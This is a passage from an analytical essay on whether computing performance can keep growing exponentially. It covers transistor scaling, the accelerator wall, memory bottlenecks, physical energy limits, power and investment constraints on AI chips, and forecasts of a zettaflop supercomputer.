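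| 5 to 3 nm | 1.6× | 1.04× | none | 1.1× |

In the last step, density still rose by more than half, but cost and power barely improved. Several factors therefore slowed at once, as the argument's critics would expect. The slowdown may not be permanent, since TSMC's newest transistors again use considerably less power.

Flat transistor costs also make specialisation less attractive. Engineers once expected dark silicon, the switched-off part of a chip, to be almost free, so they could fill it with circuits for rare tasks. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* points out that idle transistors waste money if each one costs as much as before. A phone maker can accept this because the processor is a small part of the phone's cost, but processors account for more than half of a supercomputer's purchase price.

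### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, measured how far specialised chips depend on better transistors. They used datasheets for 1,612 conventional processors and 1,001 graphics processors to estimate what a chip should achieve given its size, technology generation, clock speed and power. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement its transistors alone would explain. This ratio, which they call the chip specialisation return, measures what better design contributed.

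| Field | Total gain in performance | Gain beyond better transistors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin mining chips | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoding chips | up to 64× | none for the best chips |
| Graphics processors running games, over six years | 4–6× | 0.95–1.4× |
| Neural networks on reconfigurable chips | 9–24× | up to 6× |

On a logarithmic scale, better transistors accounted for about 92 percent of the growth in the performance of Bitcoin mining chips. If transistors stopped improving and chip design kept improving at its old rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 12 times as long. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the contribution from design did not grow in the last two years of the data.

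Neural networks did better because the field was new and researchers were still finding better ways to organise the calculation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those gains to level off too. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, explains why gains stop in older fields. Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed calculation, and the number of good ways to build a circuit for it is limited. Graphics processors improve mostly by adding copies of the same unit, which takes more transistors.

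Design improvements also have limits in principle. Designers can remove unneeded functions until only the essential parts remain, and they can split the work among parallel units until every independent step has its own unit. They can also tailor a circuit to a particular calculation, which at the extreme means storing every possible answer in a table. Such a table needs 65,536 entries for two 8-bit inputs, but about 1.8 × 10^19 for two 32-bit inputs.

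Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at 5 nanometres and projected how much performance could still improve in each field. The projected factor was 1.4 to 2.5 for graphics processors, 2.1 to 3.4 for neural networks on reconfigurable chips, and 3 to 130 for video decoding, a range too wide to be very useful as a forecast. The projected gains in energy efficiency were mostly smaller, for example 1.4 to 1.7 for graphics processors.

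Manufacturers have since gone beyond 5 nanometres, so the wall did not arrive where the study put it. AI chips also improved by more than these factors, although the study made no forecast for graphics processors running neural networks. Nvidia's published specifications make it possible to separate the number of transistors from what each one contributes:

| Nvidia chip | Transistors, billions | 16-bit teraflops | Teraflops per billion transistors |
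| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P100 (2016) | 15.3 | 21 | 1.4 |
| V100 (2017) | 21.1 | 125 | 5.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 989 | 12.4 |
| B200 (2024) | 208 | 2,250 | 10.8 |

From Nvidia's P100 to its B200, peak performance rose 106-fold. The number of transistors rose 13.6-fold, and performance per transistor rose 7.8-fold, partly because of faster clocks. So design contributed much more than in graphics or Bitcoin mining. But the gain per transistor came in two jumps, in 2017, when Nvidia introduced units for multiplying matrices, and in 2022, when it greatly enlarged their share of the work. Between the jumps, performance grew no faster than the number of transistors. This fits the study's finding that a new kind of chip brings one large gain and that later progress depends mainly on transistors.

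*Defying Moore*, however, offers some evidence that designers still had a good deal of room to improve chips without smaller transistors. It models a specialised AI chip made with 12-nanometre technology and finds that it could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre technology. The result comes from modelling and simulation, though, and a finished chip usually has overheads that a model leaves out.

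### Waiting for data

The mechanisms can also hold each other back when none of them depends on another. A program has to move data as well as calculate, and if it does these in turn, its running time is the sum of the two. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds, of which 60 go to computing and 40 to moving data, and only the arithmetic gets faster:

| Speed of arithmetic | Computing | Moving data | Total | Gain from the last doubling |
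| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60 s | 40 s | 100 s | – |
| 2× | 30 s | 40 s | 70 s | 1.43× |
| 4× | 15 s | 40 s | 55 s | 1.27× |
| 8× | 7.5 s | 40 s | 47.5 s | 1.16× |
| Unlimited | 0 s | 40 s | 40 s | – |

This is Amdahl's law again, with data movement in place of serial work. Many programs fetch the next data while they calculate, so their running time is closer to the larger of the two parts than to their sum. This makes the limit more abrupt. In the example, every second saved on arithmetic shortens the running time by a second until arithmetic takes 40 seconds, the same as data movement, and further speedups in arithmetic make no difference.

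In reality, data movement also improves, but more slowly. If arithmetic speeds up by 40 percent a year and data movement by 20 percent, the job in the table at first gets 31 percent faster each year. After ten years the rate is 24 percent, and after twenty it is 21 percent. Growth stays exponential in the long run, but at the rate of the slowest necessary part. Projecting from arithmetic alone would suggest a thousandfold gain every 21 years, when the program would eventually need 38 years.

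*Defying Moore* applies the same reasoning to AI. In its model of a large language model, 64 percent of the running time depends on arithmetic, 26 percent on how fast data arrives from memory, and 10 percent on other delays. Moving the chip from 12- to 3-nanometre technology makes the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and the delays perhaps 2.6 times shorter, but it does not speed up the memory. The total gain is

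1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

The study contrasts this with the factor of 8 traditionally expected from three generations of Moore's law. For Nvidia's move from the V100 to the A100, the model predicted a gain of 2.3 on the language model BERT, and the measured gain was 2.1. Its prediction for a recommendation system was less accurate, at 1.8 against a measured 1.2.

Real upgrades usually include faster memory, and recent AI chips show that designers can relieve a bottleneck in memory speed. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) rates chips by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, on this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents can keep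 growing faster than computing capacity only until something else becomes the bottleneck. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), that is sometimes the amount of memory, which can leave both a chip's arithmetic units and its memory connections underused.

Moving data also takes energy, often far more than calculating. Peter Kogge led DARPA's study of whether an exaflop machine was possible by 2015. In *The Tops in Flops*, Kogge (2011) put the energy for one operation at about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) at the time of the study and expected it to fall to between 5 and 10 within a decade. At one exaflop, each picojoule per operation requires one megawatt, so the operations would have needed 5 to 10 megawatts, well within DARPA's limit of 20.

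An operation on two 64-bit numbers produces a third, so almost 200 bits have to travel to or from memory, often several times. Including the energy for this movement, Kogge thought a conventional design would need at least 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation, or 1 to 10 gigawatts for an exaflop. His panel drew up a more efficient design that would need 67 megawatts, assuming that programs rarely fetched data from distant memory. A later study with less favourable assumptions raised the figure to about 500 megawatts.

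Frontier needs only about 19 picojoules per operation on Linpack, and LineShine needs about the same. Kogge was therefore far too pessimistic about Linpack, which reuses each number many times. He was much closer for programs that keep fetching new data, such as HPCG. LineShine scores a hundred times lower on HPCG than on Linpack, so if it draws similar power on both tests, each HPCG operation uses about 1,900 picojoules.

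AI chips have the same imbalance. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical energy use for current hardware (CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips). A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, whereas reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it in one operation. An H100 running at its peak uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation in total, so if arithmetic took no energy, the chip would be only about 27 percent more efficient.

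### Gains that cannot be repeated

Chip designers can halve the length of numbers only a few times. Going from 64 bits to 4 takes four halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* estimates that 16-bit matrix units do 8 times as much work per watt as ordinary 64-bit units, and that 3-bit numbers might give another factor of 5, for a combined factor of 40.

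Suppose one mechanism improves performance by a factor of 40 over ten years and then stops, while all the others together improve it by 40 percent a year. Total growth is just over 100 percent a year during that decade, then falls back to 40 percent. Every later milestone arrives 11 years earlier than it otherwise would have, but the interval between milestones returns to what it was before. Anyone who extrapolated from growth during that decade would forecast far too much improvement.

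Other large gains were also one-time gains. Google's first AI chip, the TPU, was 80 times as energy-efficient as a conventional processor on neural networks, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Google could improve the chip afterwards, but it could switch from conventional to specialised processors only once. In Bitcoin mining, combining parts of the calculation saved 20 percent, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff found few similar savings.

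Shrinking transistors kept improving performance because the same method worked again in each generation. One-time gains can have the same effect only if engineers keep finding new ones of similar size at a similar pace. The reliability of a forecast that extends recent growth in AI chips therefore depends partly on how much of that growth came from one-time gains such as shorter number formats and matrix units.

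### How much room physics leaves

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be 0 or 1 before it is erased, but afterwards it has one fixed value. Erasing it reduces the number of possible states by half, so at least a certain amount of heat has to flow into the surroundings:

E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.48 × 10^20 bits, the figure in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). Experiments have confirmed the principle, according to *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026). An H100 uses about 250 million times this minimum for a single 16-bit operation.

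Silicon chips will run into other limits long before that. Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that ordinary digital chips could reach by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy needed to switch one transistor. N is the number of transistors an operation uses, and also the number of wires. C is the capacitance of a wire per metre, L is the average wire length and V is the supply voltage. Q is set at roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum because a transistor has to hold its state reliably against thermal noise. N is taken to be between 30 and 3,000 for a 4-bit operation.

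They combined random values drawn from the plausible range of each quantity. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is a factor of about five in either direction. If energy instead rises only in proportion to the number of bits, the possible improvement is about 830-fold.

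The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Counted from the H100's release in 2022, the remaining improvement would last for the following number of years at that rate and at half of it:

| Remaining improvement over the H100 | Years at 40% a year | Years at 20% a year |
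| --- | --- | --- |
| 41× (low estimate) | 11 | 20 |
| 207× (central estimate) | 16 | 29 |
| 1,040× (high estimate) | 21 | 38 |

On the central estimate, the present rate could last until about 2038, but it would probably fall well before then because the last improvements are likely to be the hardest.

The central estimate also assumes progress that the chip industry does not expect. It allows for supply voltages as low as 0.1 volts and for much shorter wires with a lower capacitance. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects 0.6 volts in 2037, slightly less than today, and transistors about four-fifths as far apart as they are now. It projects no change in the capacitance of a given length of wire, which has stayed the same since at least 2007.

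With the roadmap's values and 300 transistors per operation, the formula gives an improvement of only about 11-fold over the H100, or 17 percent a year over the 15 years from 2022 to 2037. Designers could raise this to about 110-fold by using 30 transistors per operation. How much present technology can still improve thus depends heavily on specialisation, which tends to give its largest gains early.

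Newer estimates disagree about how much room remains. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adopts the figure of about 200 for present technology. For chips that approach Landauer's limit, it assumes about 10 bit erasures per 8-bit operation and finds room for another factor of about 3 million, which would take 44 years at 40 percent a year. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much more pessimistic estimate, with a floor for silicon of around 0.1 picojoules per operation. That can't be a floor for low-precision arithmetic, because by Forethought's figures the best chips have already reached it.

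According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), ordinary digital chips can't reach the range from 0.001 to 0.1 picojoules, which would take new kinds of device. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate for 16-bit arithmetic, about 0.003 picojoules, lies inside that range. The disagreement is largely about whether voltages and wires, which have hardly improved for years, can improve again.

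### Reversible computing and better algorithms

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. An ordinary AND gate does this because it turns two input bits into one output bit, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. A reversible gate keeps enough extra bits to recover its inputs, so in principle it can use less energy than Landauer's minimum. To benefit, the circuit also has to charge and discharge its wires slowly and recover the energy instead of turning it into heat. Each circuit usually runs slower as a result, so a machine needs more of them to do the same work in the same time.

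Engineers have shown that such circuits work on a small scale. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction, about 35 times Landauer's minimum at its operating temperature. These circuits typically run at about 4 kelvin, where kT is some 70 times smaller than at room temperature. But removing a joule of heat at 4 kelvin takes at least 70 joules of work, and real refrigerators use several times more, so cooling alone saves no energy overall.

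The 2026 paper proposes a faster design but tests it only in simulation. Ho and colleagues leave reversible circuits out of their estimate because using them would require substantially redesigning today's chips. An adder is also far from a processor that can compete with silicon on speed and price. Reversible computing therefore shows that Landauer's limit need not be final, but it doesn't show that a replacement will be ready when silicon slows.

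Better algorithms avoid the energy limit in another way, by needing fewer operations for the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance halves every six to eight months. That is much faster than chips improve. But better algorithms do not raise FLOP/s, so they cannot keep computing performance itself growing, even if users get more from each operation.

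Algorithms also have limits. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* notes that little room for improvement remains once the number of steps a method needs is only proportional to the size of the problem. For instance, a program that has to read a billion numbers needs at least a billion steps. Researchers can sometimes get around this by restating the problem so that fewer numbers matter, which makes the limits of algorithms harder to estimate than those of chips.

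## Growth from better chips and growth from more money and power

Physics limits how much a chip can do with each joule. But the owner of a large machine can raise its performance without better technology, by paying for more chips and electricity. On a chart of FLOP/s, this looks the same as growth from better chips. Growth from buying more can't last as long, though, because it takes a rising share of money and power that other people also want.

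### How much of the record came from extra power

Performance equals power times energy efficiency, so any increase in performance is the product of the increases in those two factors. ASCI Red drew 0.85 megawatts, Roadrunner 2.35 and Frontier 21.1. Power rose 2.8-fold and efficiency about 350-fold from ASCI Red to Roadrunner, which reached a petaflop. From Roadrunner to Frontier, which reached an exaflop, power rose 9-fold and efficiency only about 120-fold.

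| Step | Performance, growth per year | Power | Efficiency | Share of growth from power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASCI Red to Roadrunner, 1997–2008 | 87% | 10% | 70% | 15% |
| Roadrunner to Frontier, 2008–2022 | 65% | 17% | 41% | 31% |
| Frontier to LineShine, 2022–2026 | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |

The last column gives power's share of the rise in ln P. A machine with Frontier's efficiency and Roadrunner's power supply would have reached 0.12 exaflops. With power held constant, a thousandfold increase in performance would have taken 13 years at the first rate of efficiency growth and 20 years at the second. The actual intervals were 11 and 14 years, so efficiency growth slowed more than the milestones suggest.

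Supercomputers reached an exaflop more than four years earlier than they would have if clock speeds had stalled and nothing else had changed. If power had kept growing by 10 percent a year instead of 17, the exaflop would have come about two years later than it did with Frontier, so roughly half of the head start came from using more electricity.

LineShine has twice Frontier's performance and draws twice as much power, but it has no accelerators, so it is a poor guide to the best efficiency now available. According to figures quoted by Pilz and colleagues, the most efficient TOP500 machines went from 4.5 gigaflops per watt in 2013 to 65 in 2023. At that rate, 31 percent a year, performance would take 26 years to grow a thousandfold at constant power.

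The two factors are partly linked. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* notes that builders could add so many nodes (the separate computers that make up a large machine) only because each node did far more work per watt. If efficiency stalls, electricity use rises in proportion to the number of nodes.

### Factories and researchers

Growth from better chips also depends on rising spending, because each generation costs more to develop and manufacture. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises by about 19 percent a year.

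For decades this was affordable. When density doubles every two years, a new factory that processes as many silicon wafers as one built four years earlier produces four times as many transistors for twice the investment, so the factory cost per transistor halves. TSMC now advertises density growth that amounts to a doubling in ten years. At that rate, output rises by only 32 percent in four years, and if factory costs still doubled, the cost per transistor would rise by about half. In practice, manufacturers would probably build new generations less often, which would slow the growth of both costs and density.

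Rock's law can't hold indefinitely either. If a leading factory costs $20 billion today, one built in 40 years would cost about $20 trillion under this law, two-thirds of what the United States now produces in a year.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the research effort behind better chips. They added up the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 percent a year. The number of transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years, so each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

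Researchers became more productive in absolute terms, since the latest doubling added far more transistors than the early ones. But exponential growth requires a constant percentage rate, and maintaining that rate took more and more people. A stronger reason to doubt this rise in effort is that the spending also paid for work unrelated to density, such as designing new products. Yet even if such work took up two-thirds of the later spending and none of the earlier spending, effort on density would have risen sixfold.

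A simple model shows what happens if the research effort stops growing. Let A be the number of transistors per chip and R the number of researchers, and suppose that progress gets harder as A rises:

(dA/dt) / A = c R A^(−β)

If R grows at a steady rate n, growth in A settles at n/β. The measured values are n = 0.068 and growth of about 0.35 a year in ln A, which gives a β of about 0.19. If R then stays constant, A^β rises in a straight line and

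ln A = (0.35 / 0.068) × ln(1 + 0.068 t)

where t counts the years since R stopped growing and A is measured relative to its level at that moment. This is a power law in the long run. Growth falls from 42 percent a year to 23 percent after ten years and 16 percent after twenty. The first thousandfold increase takes 42 years instead of 20, and the second takes about 160 more. Moore's law looked like a steady exponential partly because the industry kept hiring. AI systems that do chip research would count as additional researchers and could keep R growing for longer, but the model still needs them to multiply without end.

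### AI chips

AI computing is by far the largest current case of growth through expansion. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A thousandfold increase takes 7.5 years at 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3.9 years at the 2023 rate.

The evidence is limited, although this looks like a clear case of exponential growth continuing at a slower rate. The sixfold rate lasted only about a year, too briefly to establish a trend, when Nvidia's new H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT. The later rate is based on about two and a half years of data. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, appear in the accounts.

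Growth in the total stock of computing power changes later than growth in sales. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, and later found that it tripled in 2025. By November 2026, yearly growth had slowed to 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock has to fall to that rate as older purchases make up less of the total.

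Quarterly spending data from Epoch AI make it possible to separate better chips from larger budgets:

| Year | Spending on AI chips, 2025 dollars | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

In 2024 larger budgets supplied about 85 percent of the growth, measured in logarithms. In 2025 they supplied less than half, because buyers switched to Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips just as spending growth slowed. One source of growth made up for another, as the argument's supporters describe. But a new chip generation brings such a jump only every few years. These figures also count operations with more bits as more computing power. Counted in 8-bit operations, the computing power newly installed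 in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024.

### AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew equally from more chips and faster chips. This split makes the contribution of better technology look larger than it was, because some of the gain per chip came from using more power. Total power grew faster than the number of chips, so power per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, rose about 25 percent a year. Most of the rest of the gain per chip came from better energy efficiency. When the growth from extra power is counted separately, it makes up about 70 percent of the total, and better technology makes up about 30 percent.

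The performance of the leading machines owned by companies grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those owned by governments and universities. Both groups could buy much the same chips, so most of the gap must come from differences in spending.

The performance of the fastest machine grew more slowly than the trend for the ten leading machines. Summit, an American government machine, led in early 2019 with 27,648 chips and 13 megawatts of power. Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, led in March 2025 with 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts. Its 16-bit performance was a little over 50 times Summit's, which is growth of about 90 percent a year, compared with 150 percent for the ten leading machines. Summit was well above the trend line of its time, and Pilz and colleagues left data from before 2019 out of the fit because they had too little of it.

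The record has risen faster since then. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power. Computing capacity therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so efficiency improves by 43 percent a year. Power again accounts for about 70 percent of the growth, more than twice its share of the growth from the petaflop to the exaflop.

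According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the power needed per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because performance per watt and performance per dollar improve at about the same rate. A company that doubles its chip budget therefore needs about twice as much power, so a shortage of either money or power limits how much of the other it can use.

### Why larger budgets buy growth more slowly

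Larger investments also take longer to complete. In an analysis based on spending up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated the time from planning to use for different sizes of investment:

| What has to happen | Investment in computing by one company | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
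| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and to look at the returns before paying for the next step, because nobody knows how much a thousandfold larger investment would earn. Each lead time then adds to the time between steps, which slows growth. If investors instead committed to several expansions at once, long lead times would only delay growth. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. At the growth it estimated for OpenAI, 2.2-fold a year, a company would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

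The growth rate would keep falling under such a rule. Suppose the first tenfold increase in investment takes three years, close to OpenAI's pace, and each later one takes a year longer than the one before. The first thousandfold increase then takes 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 years, the second takes 21 years and the third takes 30. Investment would still grow without limit, faster than any power law but more slowly than any exponential. Better chips would add their own growth.

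So far the forecast slowdown hasn't shown up in the leading companies' spending. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending on computing was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Builders have also been quicker than expected. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt data centres can take two years or less to build, and xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. The lead-time analysis also allows for a much weaker effect, in which each tenfold increase adds as little as four months.

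Suppliers have had more trouble keeping up. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter about the agency's findings, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines, and adds that manufacturers are cautious about building new factories. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of power plants at data centres, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. I think AI companies have probably grown so fast partly by using spare capacity elsewhere, such as in existing chip factories and power grids, which they can do only once.

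### How long power and spending can keep doubling

If an input grows faster than the total supply it comes from, the time until it reaches a given share is

T = ln(S / S₀) / (g − h)

where S₀ is its present share, S the share in question, g its growth rate and h the growth rate of the total, both as yearly increases in the logarithm.

For electricity, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Brookings, an American think tank, puts the use of all data centres in 2024 at 415 terawatt-hours, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. That implies a world total equivalent to a constant 3,200 gigawatts. AI chips running at full load would take about 0.9 percent of it. If the total grows by 2.5 percent a year, the shares come out as follows, counting from the end of 2025:

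| Growth in AI's power use | Years to 10% of world electricity | Years to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every year | 3.5 | 7 |
| 50% a year | 6 | 12 |
| 25% a year | 12 | 24 |

The starting figure has little effect on the projected dates. The 30-gigawatt estimate is based on a data centre drawing 2.5 times the rated power of its chips in total, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the factor at roughly two. The lower factor would give 24 gigawatts, but with yearly doubling it would delay each date by only about four months.

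The growth rate matters much more, and forecasters disagree about it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power needs of data centres have been doubling roughly every year. On that trend, American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of American industry in 2025. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. It projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple in five years, growing 25 percent a year.

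Recent data fall between the two. According to the IEA, AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but the capacity of the most advanced sites more than tripled in 18 months, slightly faster than doubling every year. Consumption lags behind capacity because operators fill new sites gradually. Ostrovsky argues that supply will probably follow demand, since electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. That is a good reason to expect companies to outbid other buyers for power, but paying more doesn't get gas turbines built sooner if the factories are already at full capacity.

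Spending reaches its limits about as soon. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, their hardware and networks came to 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. The IEA expects capital spending by the largest technology companies to grow by 75 percent in 2026. If AI investment in the United States kept growing at that rate while GDP grew by 5 percent a year, it would reach 5 percent of GDP in two and a half years and 10 percent in just under four. All private investment in the country, including housing, is a little under a fifth of GDP. Epoch AI also found that the combined capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by late 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors.

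Suppose AI's power use doubles every year until it reaches 10 percent of world electricity and then grows only as fast as the total, while efficiency improves by 40 percent a year throughout. Computing power at first grows 2.8-fold a year, fast enough for a thousandfold increase in 6.7 years. After three and a half years, the limit on power cuts growth to about 44 percent a year. The thousandfold increase therefore takes 12.6 years in all, until about mid-2038, and the next one would take 19. Growth is slower but still exponential, as the argument implies, provided efficiency keeps improving. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that ordinary digital chips will run out of room for such improvement at about the same time, also around 2038.

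## Forecasts of the zettaflop and which operations count

At a constant growth rate, the 455-fold gain from LineShine to a zettaflop takes T years, where

T = ln(455) / g = 6.12 / g

At 40 percent a year, g is 0.336 and T is 18.2 years, which puts the zettaflop in August 2044. Other rates from the record of supercomputers give very different dates:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years from June 2026 | Zettaflop |
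| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | all 500 machines together, before 2013 | 10.4 | late 2036 |
| 65% | Roadrunner to Frontier | 12.2 | 2038 |
| 40% | all 500 machines together, since 2013 | 18.2 | 2044 |
| 31% | leading machine, since November 2020 | 22.7 | early 2049 |
| 19% | leading machine, since Frontier | 35.2 | 2061 |

The slower the growth, the more a small error in the rate matters. With one extra percentage point of annual growth, the zettaflop arrives about five weeks earlier at 80 percent a year, four to five months earlier at 40 percent, and 19 months earlier at 19 percent. The starting point matters less. If LineShine were twice as fast, the zettaflop would arrive only two years earlier at 40 percent growth.

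The 40 percent rate has the best support, but applying it to the fastest machine assumes that the fastest machine keeps its current share of the total, about 11 percent. All of these dates also assume that g stays constant. If g started at the 40 percent rate and halved every 20 years, the fastest machine would not reach a zettaflop until 2055. If g halved every ten years, the fastest machine would level off at about 280 exaflops and never reach a zettaflop.

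### How much power it would take

The five exascale machines range in efficiency from 26 gigaflops per watt for Intel's Aurora to 63 for JUPITER, calculated from the scores and power figures in TOP500 (2026). LineShine reaches 52, the same as Frontier at its debut. At that efficiency, a zettaflop machine would need about 19 gigawatts. Running it for a year would take 168 terawatt-hours, or 40 percent of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2024. Even at JUPITER's efficiency, it would need 16 gigawatts.

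A zettaflop machine built later would need less power, provided that efficiency keeps improving. If efficiency improves 31 percent a year from JUPITER's level, the machine would need about 950 megawatts in late 2036 and about 120 in 2044. Reaching 120 megawatts requires a 136-fold gain in efficiency, which is most of the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues' central estimate allows for chips of JUPITER's generation. At the 17 percent a year that the industry roadmap implies, a zettaflop machine in 2044 would still need about 900 megawatts.

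### The published forecasts

In 2018, when the fastest machine ran at about 0.15 exaflops, a team from China's National University of Defense Technology forecast a zettascale machine for 2035. It would use up to 100 megawatts and have 100,000 nodes, each with a peak of 10 petaflops. Reaching a zettaflop by 2035 required growth of 68 percent a year. This is the straight-line forecast that Végh criticised, and the team itself had noted the slowdown around 2013. Since then the record has grown by only about 40 percent a year.

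The design would also depend on programs that move little data between nodes relative to the computing they do. The links between nodes would carry 1.6 terabits, or 25 billion 64-bit numbers, per second. To avoid waiting for data, a node would have to do 400,000 operations for every number it received.

Intel made the boldest claim. In 2016 its exascale architect, Al Gara, discussed how supercomputers might reach 100 exaflops by 2030, according to The Next Platform (2017). In October 2021 its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, promised ten times that performance three years sooner. The Next Platform (2023) quotes him as aiming for "zettascale in 2027" and a thousandfold gain in five years, or about fourfold a year.

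Raja Koduri, who ran Intel's accelerated computing group, confirmed to Cutress (2022), in *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri*, that this meant one machine and 64-bit arithmetic. Intel's plan multiplied four gains:

- 16 from chip architecture
- 2 from power delivery and cooling
- 3 from moving data more efficiently
- 5 from better manufacturing

Multiplying the factors gives 480, which would raise the two exaflops Intel expected Aurora to exceed to about 0.96 zettaflops. Cutress objected that some of the factors overlap and so cannot simply be multiplied. The TOP500 trend at the time pointed to only about 10 exaflops by 2027. Koduri conceded that the most ambitious improvements within existing node types would yield a factor of perhaps 20 to 30. The rest had to come from redesigning the whole system, and he did not disclose how.

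Aurora then scored 1.012 exaflops on Linpack, half of Intel's starting figure. Intel's Jeff McVeigh told Sieslack in *Intel Lays Out Path to Zettascale* that the plan also included an intermediate stage in 2024 and 2025, built around a chip called Falcon Shores. In January 2025 Intel decided to use that chip only for internal testing, according to Fortune's *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach* (2025). Intel then turned to Crescent Island, a chip for running trained AI models, with customer tests expected in the second half of 2026 and a possible successor in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's roadmaps examined*. A double-precision zettaflop by 2028 is now out of reach.

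In 2023, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, forecast a later date by extending two trends. Supercomputer performance had doubled every 1.2 years and efficiency every 2.2 years. At those rates, a zettascale machine would arrive around 2035, run at 2,140 gigaflops per watt and draw about 500 megawatts. "It's not practical for us to do that," she said, and compared the power to that of a nuclear plant. Later that year, AMD's Foley (2023) showed a slide that puts a nuclear plant at about one gigawatt, roughly twice what the machine would draw.

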